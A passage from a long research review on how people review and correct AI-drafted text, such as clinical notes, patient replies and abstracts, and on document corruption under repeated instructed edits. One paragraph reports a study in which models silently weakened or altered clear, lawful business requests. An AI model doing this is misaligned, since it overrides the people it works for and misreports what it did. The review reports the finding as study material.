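More automation clearly helped while it worked. The evidence for the other results is weaker than it looks from the p-values, because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double each p-value, leaving only the first row significant. Results also varied between experiments. With more automation, people felt less burdened in six experiments, equally burdened in four, and more burdened in two.

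The last row is probably the most relevant to editing. In the second row, "breaks down" means that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task themselves. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice without noticing as a sign of poor situation awareness. It also put answers to questions about the state of the task in the same row, so the average doesn't measure how often people accept a wrong output.

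### Where the losses grow

The meta-analysis found the biggest losses where automation went from only analysing information to choosing what to do. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of automation. In those six, the average tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a breakdown.

The second figure is striking, but it seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin. The individual results imply that the other four didn't measure performance after a breakdown. The generation effect makes the idea plausible, but two experiments from one laboratory can't establish it.

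Both ways of editing cross this line before the reviewer does anything, because the system has already chosen what to tell the patient. Whether the correction also crosses it depends on the instruction. A surgeon who writes "change six hours to two hours" has chosen the correction and left only the typing to the system. If the surgeon writes "correct the fasting advice" instead, the system chooses the new number and the surgeon has to judge whether it is right. If the line matters as much as the meta-analysis suggests, vague instructions are riskier than specific ones, and specific instructions may be nearly as safe as editing by hand.

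The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the advice that a medium amount of automation is best, which Endsley and Kiris's results had encouraged. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit in routine work and some extra risk when the automation failed. A designer would have to decide whether performance in routine work or during failures matters more.

### Nuclear operators who did not fit the rule

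Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and most of the tasks were simplified. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether the rule also holds for professionals. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with either no automated help or one of three degrees of computer support.

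Situation awareness rose with more automation, when the rule says it should fall. Workload and performance during faults showed none of the predicted effects. The statistics for awareness were borderline (p = .05), as Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation that covers this and three other nuclear studies:

- In a French simulator, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during faults. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and nobody required them to use the automation. If each person tried every version, the published statistics imply that there were only about six of them.
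- In a 2009 study, automation started a whole plant from cold and brought it to half power. The researchers searched for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable ones, but after experts had examined these they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study varied the displays, staffing and difficulty, but apparently not the degree of automation.
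- In the remaining study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification.

Editing is also hard to classify by degree of automation. Giving an instruction looks more automated than typing if we consider who produces the words, but the difference is smaller if we consider who makes the decisions, since a surgeon may make the same ones either way.

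Jamieson and Skraaning also compiled the experiments with realistic tasks, four from the meta-analysis and two of their own. Five of the six measured situation awareness. Of those five, four found no change with more automation, and the nuclear experiment with licensed crews found an improvement.

### Which system failed

Wickens and Onnasch's reply raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. The most important is that the automation apparently never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer support for the procedures kept working. Support that helps people manage faults might easily improve their performance in such a case. The equivalent in a hospital would be a patient with an unusual problem and an AI draft that deals with it correctly, which wouldn't test whether the doctor would notice a wrong draft.

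The second objection concerns the awareness questionnaire, in which operators were asked after each scenario which readings had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues seem to be right here too, because catching a failure depends on knowing the system's current state.

They also pointed out that the operators' ratings supported the rule. Operators reported significantly more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation (p < .01), but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because measured performance hadn't changed. The remaining objections were that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the experiment didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance during faults.

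In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each objection and still conclude that designers of complex systems have little evidence for the rule. That seems a fair description of the evidence, but the rule may still hold for experts, because failing to find an effect in a small experiment is weak evidence that there isn't one.

One experiment in Jamieson and Skraaning's own compilation points the other way. Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots in a full-scale simulator in 2001, and the meta-analysis cites their study as a case where automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists only the routine benefit. The study involved professionals and faulty automation, so its conditions are closer to those of a doctor given a wrong draft than the nuclear experiments' are.

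No decisive test seems to have followed by December 2026. Instead, the two critics turned to what counts as a failure. In 2024 they proposed separating faults in the automation itself from faults in what surrounds it (such as a broken sensor that feeds it false readings) and from designs that people can't easily understand or predict. More than a dozen researchers commented, and many agreed that experiments should use more realistic failures.

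The cataract study had all three kinds of failure: the false sentence about needles, the dollar prices caused by an incomplete prompt, and the instructions that went wrong because they relied on counting sentences. A reviewer can learn to check for dollar prices or trouble with sentence numbers, but knowing the system's habits wouldn't have helped much with the false sentence about needles. In most automation experiments, the failures came at random, so participants couldn't learn to expect particular ones. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well a reviewer who knows a system's habits would do.

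## What clinicians and authors change when they edit AI drafts directly

Doctors who use AI drafts every day have time to learn a system's usual patterns. Hospital records often keep both the draft and the version the doctor signed, and comparing the two shows what doctors change by hand in ordinary work.

### What doctors change in their notes

Some of the best records of these edits come from ambient AI, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts of 200 notes with the versions that 73 clinicians signed at a Californian medical center. The notes covered 33 specialties and came from two commercial systems. The clinicians made 1,804 changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. The researchers grouped these into 713 edited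 passages and gave each one or more subject labels.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
| --- | --- |
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names, pronouns and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday words swapped for medical terms, or the reverse | 7.2% |
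| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

Most of these edits went beyond polishing. Clinicians corrected drug names and doses, changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, and fixed which side of the body a problem was on. But the labels record only the topic of an edit, not whether the draft was wrong. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as a symptom edit, though the original may have been true. The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they leave a draft unchanged.

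In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same group (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 clinicians, half in primary care and half in other specialties, why they edit drafts. Twenty-six talked about making notes shorter or more professional, 25 about adding the detail their specialty needs, and 25 about billing, legal protection or matching the certainty of a statement to the evidence. Only 17 talked about correcting inaccuracies such as misheard words or statements attributed to the wrong person.

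Some of those inaccuracies were serious. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, and another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. Several clinicians said the software turned their "possibly" into a definite diagnosis.

Clinicians would still do much of the other editing even if every draft were accurate. Billing requires an oncologist to list details that nobody would say to a patient, and a surgeon may have to record weeks of physical therapy before an insurer will approve an operation. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, also note that drafts often use everyday language, which doctors tend to replace with medical terms. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how many errors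 a draft contained.

Three of the clinicians wanted to be able to give the software new instructions, as they could with ChatGPT. This suggests some demand for editing by instruction among people who now rewrite the drafts themselves.

### Errors that leave no trace in the log

To know how good reviewers are at catching errors, we need a fraction:

detection rate = errors corrected / errors in the draft

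An edit log shows, at best, how many errors a doctor corrected, not how many the drafts contained. Suppose two doctors each correct eight errors in a week, but one had drafts with 10 errors and the other had drafts with 40. The first caught 80% of them and the second 20%, yet their logs could look identical. A draft with no edits is just as ambiguous, because it may have had no errors or the doctor may not have read it. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the signed notes were correct, so their study can't measure the share of errors caught.

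In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 AI drafts of notes from their own clinics during a two-month pilot in 2024. They found that 18% of the drafts had omissions, 11.5% contained invented statements, and 9.3% misattributed material from the conversation or included material from it that didn't belong. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft, for example, told the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

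The software's vendor separately supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. A physician who changes 2% of the words may have reviewed the note carelessly, or may have found and corrected its only error, such as a wrong dose.

Taylor and colleagues don't report whether physicians corrected the errors they had rated. If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes in the pilot, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error, but we don't know from this study how many of those errors reached the patient's record.

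Omissions are the errors most likely to escape both the reviewer and the researcher. To notice one, the doctor has to remember the visit and compare it with the draft. The interviewed clinicians often had to add which symptoms the patient had denied having. A note that doesn't mention chest pain still reads well, but the next doctor can't tell whether anybody asked about it.

The physicians in the pilot rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. They could report only the omissions they still remembered, so the 18% figure may be too low.

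*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of this software, reports that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences had content missing from the note. It found that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm. Multiplying the figures gives harmful inventions in 0.65% of note sentences and harmful omissions in 0.58% of transcript sentences. Because a conversation usually has far more sentences than the note, these similar rates imply more harmful omissions than harmful inventions per visit. With 200 sentences in the conversation and 40 in the note, there would be about 1.2 harmful omissions and 0.3 harmful inventions.

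This suggests that asking reviewers to look for false statements would miss much of the problem, whether they then correct the draft directly or by instruction. It isn't a reason to go back to unaided notes, because the review also reports that AI was less likely than clinicians to leave things out.

### Who reviewed the dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues also write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). Professional transcriptionists did most of the correcting in that study, so the reduction is not strong evidence that doctors catch most errors.

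The study covered 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Software turned each recording into text, a transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers replayed each recording at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared each stage with that transcript to count the errors. The two percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or legal proceedings.

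| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors from 468 to 41. The doctors then reduced it to 21, or by about half. With so few errors left for the doctors to correct, their true rate of reduction could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

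That half is probably a better guide to a doctor reviewing an AI draft than the headline figure, but it could be too high or too low. These doctors were checking their own words, and some speech recognition mistakes, such as "cereal" for "serial", are easy to spot. But a professional had already corrected the text, which gave the doctors less reason to look closely. The transcriptionists presumably had the recording to check against, and an AI system that keeps a transcript could give doctors the same help.

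Missing words were somewhat harder to catch here too. The doctors' review reduced them by 24%, from 174 to 133, and all other errors by 32%. One prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, should have read every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

Annotators miss some errors even when they check notes carefully against a recording. In a subset of 33 notes, two annotators found 329 errors between them, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the rest were minor slips in ordinary English. If each annotator found about 250 errors, each caught about 68% of what the other had found. Assuming that each also caught 68% of all the errors, the notes contained about 365, including about 36 that neither annotator found. The real number is probably higher, because an error that one person overlooks is likely to be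 hard for the other to see. A hospital could have two people check the same drafts independently and use the same calculation to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

Planting errors, as in Biro's experiment with replies to patients, gives the denominator more directly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar study of mammograms, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

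The experiment shows how many errors an edit log could miss. A radiologist who accepted all 12 wrong suggestions would leave a log with no corrections, as would one who had received only correct suggestions. However, choosing one rating for an image is a different task from reading a page of claims, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

Few medical studies have tested the human-factors explanations for such failures. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that the studies it covered rarely mentioned out-of-the-loop problems and did not systematically test for them in advance.

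### Replies to patients

When hospitals offer AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians usually ignore the draft and write their own. The first four rows below come from *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which used the activity logs of a New York health system.

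| Who had access to drafts | Share of drafts used | Change in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | – |
| 119 doctors, nurses and other staff | 12% | – |
| 162 clinicians | 20% | None in reading, writing or replying |
| 52 physicians, compared with 70 without drafts | – | Longer reading, no change in replying |
| 75 professionals in New York | 19.4% | Turnaround 6.76% faster |

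These results come from clinicians' normal work. In the first deployment, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, whereas the cataract surgeons left 76% unchanged. In the fourth, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantially changed the rest.

The saving in New York was about 20 seconds per message, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Some of that saving may not be due to the drafts, because clinicians presumably chose the good ones, which tend to answer simple questions they could have answered quickly anyway. The deployment with 52 physicians avoids much of this problem because the timing of their access was randomized, and it showed no saving in reply time.

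Unused drafts also take time if people read them. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. TechTarget quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft more than doubles the time spent on a message.

Clinicians may still find the work easier. Physician's Weekly reports that in the deployment with 162 clinicians, the average task-load score fell from 61.31 to 47.26 among the 73 who completed surveys before and after. The clinicians who didn't complete both may have liked the drafts less.

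The largest number in this literature is the 146,000 conversations in the paper by Seegmiller and colleagues, which were patients' messages with replies that clinicians had written. The researchers trained the models on about 144,000 of them and measured the drafts on three test sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement says that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, but the researchers didn't time anyone editing.

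The Dartmouth researchers had a language model estimate the editing by comparing each AI draft with a clinician's reply. In one test, drafts from small models with minimal prompting covered 26% of the content of the clinicians' replies, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in those replies. A clinician who wanted exactly the same reply would have to delete the other 93%. Real reviewers are less demanding, so this method probably overstates the editing they would do. The claim that editing could take longer than writing is therefore an inference from comparing texts, and the researchers leave measuring the actual time to future work.

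Unlike an edit log, this method can reveal omissions that a reviewer might accept, because the clinician writes a reply without seeing a draft. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues found that models were particularly poor at asking patients such questions. A doctor reviewing the AI's reply might find nothing false in it and send it.

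### Repairing sentences but not the whole

Keystroke records show how people edit in more detail than comparing two versions does. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 sessions in which people with relevant experience revised abstracts of computer science papers. Each of the 45 papers had its original abstract and an AI-written one, and editors had an incentive to produce a version that reviewers would accept. The researchers scored the text on 25 language measures and combined these into broader qualities such as agency (whether it is clear who does what) and coherence (how well the sentences connect).

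Before editing, the AI abstracts had better sentences but were less coherent overall. Editors improved the weakest passages most, mainly by replacing words and phrases in place, and tended to make the strongest passages slightly worse. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, since a passage with an unusually low score is likely to move towards the average after almost any change.

The gap in coherence between the AI and human abstracts remained after editing. Only 19% of the bursts of editing involved restructuring, and these did relatively little to improve weak passages. When editors with at least a master's degree knew that an AI had written the abstract, the share of restructuring in their edits fell by 16 percentage points and the share of substitutions rose by 19. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. People may also be reluctant to put much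 work into rebuilding something a machine produced in seconds. Doctors reviewing AI drafts always know where the text came from, so they may also be inclined to make substitutions rather than restructure it.

When the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit the same abstracts, the models also improved sentences without improving coherence. When asked to revise only the part that a person had edited, they often changed text outside it. Explicitly telling them to keep to the same scope helped, but they still made more changes of a sentence or longer than the human editors had. A reviewer who edits by instruction has to check each of those extra changes.

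All of these measures concern writing quality, so an abstract can score well on them while misreporting the paper's results. Someone who edits phrase by phrase could easily correct a wrong number and leave unchanged a conclusion that was based on it. Measuring how often that happens would require abstracts with known factual errors.

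## Documents damaged by repeated instructed revision

Correcting one sentence by hand leaves the rest of the document unchanged, but a system that carries out an instruction by rewriting the whole document has to copy everything else correctly, possibly dozens of times on a long project. The eye surgeons usually noticed when a rewrite went wrong, but their drafts were only a few sentences long, and few people would reread a forty-page report after every instruction.

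In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens to longer documents when nobody rereads them. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They had 19 language models carry out 20 instructions in a row on each document. By the end, three of the strongest models had lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half.

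### A ledger taken apart and put back together

Edits are hard to score automatically because somebody has to write out the correct result for each one. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using instructions that can be reversed. For example, one instruction tells the model to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into one file per expense category. A second instruction, given in a new session with no memory of the first, tells it to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage.

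The two instructions make one round trip, and each document goes through ten round trips. The ledger has ten pairs of instructions, including one that converts the amounts to euros and back. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs, so some of their pairs are used more than once.

The reconstruction score measures how much of the original is left:

reconstruction score after *k* instructions = similarity between the original and the document after *k*/2 round trips

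The similarity score runs from 0 to 100%. For each field, the researchers wrote a separate program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

GPT 5.4 also judged the similarity, but on the harder comparisons its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the original. This is a reason to be cautious about using one model to check whether another has damaged a document.

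| Model | After 2 instructions | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT-4o, the model the eye surgeons used, lost more than half the content in DELEGATE-52 after two instructions, but it rarely made errors on the surgeons' small changes to short drafts. The DELEGATE-52 documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it didn't need. Scores like these are therefore weak evidence about short replies to patients.

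The damage depended heavily on the kind of document. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code almost intact, scoring at least 98% after 20 instructions. Microsoft's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, put the average loss in Python at less than 1%. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose, which is what most reviewers of AI drafts read.

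Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98%. That threshold may be too low for medical or legal text, since the missing 2% could include a dose or a deadline.

### A few large failures

Most of the damage came in sudden losses, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues counted a large failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures caused at least 80% of the damage for every model. On other round trips, the document often came back nearly perfect.

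Few documents therefore scored close to the average of 80.9. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had at least one large failure in 20 instructions. The published figures imply that those runs lost about 50 points each to large failures, while smaller slips took off an average of about three points per run across all runs. For GPT 5.4, 55% of runs had a large failure, and the average loss in those runs was similar.

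A few good rewrites give a reviewer only weak evidence that the next one will be good. Only 6.5% of Gemini's first round trips had a large failure, so somebody trying out the system would probably see it work well. They might then check less carefully, as people did with the automatic monitors in the complacency experiments.

A large failure ought to be easier to notice than a small one, but it depends on what has changed. The researchers divided the damage into two parts. They counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after the edits. If entries were missing, they attributed that part of the loss to deletion, and the rest to corruption, meaning content that was still there but wrong:

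- deletion = 1 − share of the original number of elements still present
- corruption = share still present − reconstruction score

Suppose a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80%. Of the 20 points lost, 5 come from deletion and 15 from corruption.

Deletion caused 70 to 73% of the damage in the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% in the two Claude 4.6 models. A reviewer may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but if the system has converted every amount back from euros at the wrong rate, the ledger still has the right number of entries, and the reviewer has to check the amounts to find the error.

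The contrast between weak and strong models is probably less sharp than those percentages suggest. Under the counting method, a ledger that lost one entry and gained an invented one is classed as corrupted, with no deletion recorded. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, deletion made up 28% to 43% of them, depending on the model. By both methods, most of the damage from the stronger models was altered content.

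### More instructions and longer documents

Damage kept growing for as long as the researchers kept giving instructions. After 100 instructions, GPT 5.4's score had fallen below 60%. But the losses slowed. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same proportion on every round trip as on the first, it would have ended the standard test at about 56% instead of 71.5%.

Repetition explains at least part of the slowdown. GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated the same pair of instructions ten times, compared with 67% when the pairs varied. The gap was roughly 20 points for each of the four models in this comparison. A model that converts amounts to euros correctly once will probably do so again, but a new kind of edit can introduce new errors. Real projects usually involve varied requests, so the standard test, which repeats some of its edits, may understate the damage from a given number of instructions.

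Early scores were also poor predictors of final scores. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two instructions, but GPT 5 ended at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

The researchers tested the effect of length by cutting five long documents to several sizes and giving GPT 5.4 the same instructions for each size.

| Length of document | After 2 instructions | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
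| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two instructions and 3.6 points after 20. These five documents were all lists, such as calendars and playlists, so the figures may not apply to a long report.

Unneeded files also did some harm. GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8% without them. A reviewer can get this improvement without extra work by giving the system only the document that needs editing.

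### What 20 unchecked instructions leave out

The test included no reviewer, so it can't measure how much damage one would catch. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as silent, but they didn't ask anyone to look for them. Their figures give a rough idea of what checking could achieve. If a reviewer caught every large failure and got a clean result on the next attempt, the damage from Gemini 3.1 Pro would fall from about 22 points to 3 (before counting points that it later regained), and the damage from GPT 5.4 would fall from about 33 to 6. Real reviewers would miss some failures, but restoring an earlier version after even half of them would still reduce the damage considerably.

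In their follow-up, the researchers call the benchmark a stress test that doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34% over 20 instructions. They also write that commercial systems can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialised tools. That seems likely, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the follow-up gives no scores for them.

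In the paper's test with basic tools, four models could read and write files and run Python code, which should have let them change one part of a document without touching the rest. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of about six points. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 lost about three points each, and the two weaker models lost eight or nine. The researchers don't present this as a test of the best available software.

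The instructions were also much more demanding than a typical correction, such as changing "six hours" to "two hours". Laban and colleagues chose edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting a ledger by category. In separate tests with GPT 5.2, edits that needed one kind of operation scored 94.0% after a single round trip, and those that needed five scored 82.6%. Edits to individual words and phrases tended to do less damage than splitting and merging, although the type of operation explained very little of the variation.

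A round trip has two further weaknesses as a measure. First, it can't show which of the two instructions the model carried out badly. Somebody who wants a ledger split into files usually doesn't want it merged again, so part of the damage comes from a step that most users wouldn't request. Second, a model that only half carries out the first instruction has less to undo. The researchers found that models had attempted only part of the instruction in one in six of the about 12,400 steps they checked, which may have inflated the scores. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark, avoids both problems by using a program to check the finished document that the instruction asked for.

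All 19 models are now out of date, and no DELEGATE-52 scores for their successors seem to have appeared by December 2026. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o's November 2024 version and GPT 5.4. Current models probably score considerably higher than 71.5%, but any specific figure would be a guess. For short documents and small corrections, the damage may already be negligible.

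### Whether newer models do what the reviewer asks

A reviewer needs the system to preserve the document and also make the requested change, but a reconstruction score doesn't measure whether it made the change. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 models, including some newer than those in DELEGATE-52.

The models had to write texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count with certain phrases kept in. After each attempt, a program listed the requirements still unmet, and the model had up to eight revisions to meet them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the best models, a precise instruction about form therefore almost always works within eight revisions.

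Weaker models failed in ways that more feedback didn't fix. One usually left the word count unchanged when told to add up to 20 words or remove up to ten. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and once a run did this, it was much less likely to succeed. Deleting the earlier conversation made models more likely to produce something new, but it didn't reliably help them meet the requirements. A reviewer who gets the same wrong text back twice should probably stop giving instructions and type the correction.

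Model size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76% of cases on average, compared with 56% for Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large. Better first drafts alone do not explain the difference, because when Llama and three other models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama finished at least 42 percentage points ahead in every comparison.

These requirements concern form, though, and a program can check them completely. A revision could have reached exactly 80 words by making a true sentence false and still counted as a success, provided it kept the required phrases. The feedback was also far more thorough than a busy doctor would give.

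At the other extreme, a reviewer might just ask the system to check its work. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had models and people review their own answers without any new information. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the models' accuracy barely changed, while people's rose from 83% to 88%. When estimating the rating that went with a film review, all five of the main models made errors 5% to 29% larger on the second attempt, whereas people's errors shrank by 18%.

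Most of those models were old, including GPT-4o, but two from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer by rereading it, so it mostly generates a new one. An instruction such as "the fasting time should be two hours" supplies the missing information, unlike "please double-check this". For almost every source of answers, people's revisions did no net harm, even when a model's answers were better than their own first attempts. This is mildly encouraging for human review, although rating films is very different from checking medical advice.

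Models also sometimes change what the user asked for, and greater ability may not fix this. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8% of the requests, Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7% and GPT-6.2 Sol for 12.4%. The average for the 13 non-Claude models was 5.8%.

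These rates come from first drafts and could be much lower when a reviewer asks for one specific correction. If the behavior carries over to corrections, a surgeon who asks for "do not eat for two hours" might get "try to avoid eating for about two hours". A change display would mark the sentence as new, but the surgeon would still have to compare its wording with the instruction.

### Changes that should spread further

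A system can also do exactly what the reviewer asked and still leave the document wrong, if other passages depend on the one that changed. *EditPropBench* found that models editing scientific manuscripts often miss these passages when the connection is only implicit. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether models catch such dependencies in plans, invoices and other structured lists that a user and a model had built up in conversation.

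The user asked for one local change, and the model had to find everything else that needed changing as a result. Moving a flight by a day, for instance, might also mean moving a hotel booking. Kikuta counted a revision as correct only if every item in the list matched the right answer. Given both the list and the conversation, the six models got between 68.3% and 93.0% of cases right at the first attempt. Most of the errors were necessary changes that the models missed, rather than unnecessary changes that they made.

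A change display shows only the edits that were made, so the reviewer has to remember unprompted that a related detail, such as a hotel booking, also needed to change. People who edit the draft directly have the same problem. Nobody seems to have compared people and models on the same documents with known dependencies, so it isn't clear which workflow leaves more contradictions.

Using extra computing to have a model reconsider its own changes improved accuracy a little for all six models. Generating a few versions and having the model choose the best usually worked better. Keeping only the changes that appeared in every version reduced accuracy by at least 13%, because this discarded any correct change that even one version had missed. Reviewers who compare several drafts could make the same mistake if they left the text unchanged wherever the drafts differed.

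### Rewriting or editing in place

Much of the risk to text that should stay the same comes from the AI system writing it out again, because the system can miscopy it. A system that edits in place, as a person with a keyboard does, avoids these copying errors by leaving the rest of the document as it is.

Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, compared pairs of small models trained on the same examples. One model in each pair wrote out the whole corrected text, while the other moved a cursor through the draft, deleting and inserting words. On a standard set of editing tasks, the cursor model scored higher on SARI, which measures how closely the words an editor adds, keeps and deletes match those in reference edits. Its lead was 7.2 points in the smaller pair and 4.5 in the larger. The cursor model also needed a third as many steps.

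However, the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving text alone when it was already correct. The second result is surprising because editing in place should be good at leaving text alone. It shows that editing in place prevents a model from miscopying a good sentence, but not from changing it unnecessarily. Diab's models had at most 300 million parameters, far fewer than the models people use for drafting, so larger models could easily behave differently.

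The tool test in DELEGATE-52 doesn't show whether small, targeted edits would reduce the damage from larger models, because these models could make such edits but more often wrote files out in full. GPT 4.1 wrote out the full file for 75% of its edits and used code for 10%, while the figures for GPT 5.4 were 49% and 45%. Many of the tasks required moving most of the text anyway.

For an ordinary correction to a long document, editing in place still seems safer, whether a person or a system does it. If the software applies an instruction only to a passage the reviewer has selected, the rest of the document is as safe as under direct editing. The reviewer then has to check that passage and look for anything elsewhere that depends on it.

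## Programmers checking a coding agent's work for hidden defects

A coding agent is an AI system that directly writes and changes the files of a software project. A programmer who finds a mistake in its work can fix the code by hand or tell the agent to fix it, the same choice the eye surgeons had. Code is easier to study than prose because researchers can plant a defect, such as a billing program that fails to subtract refunds, and know for certain whether a reviewer fixed it.

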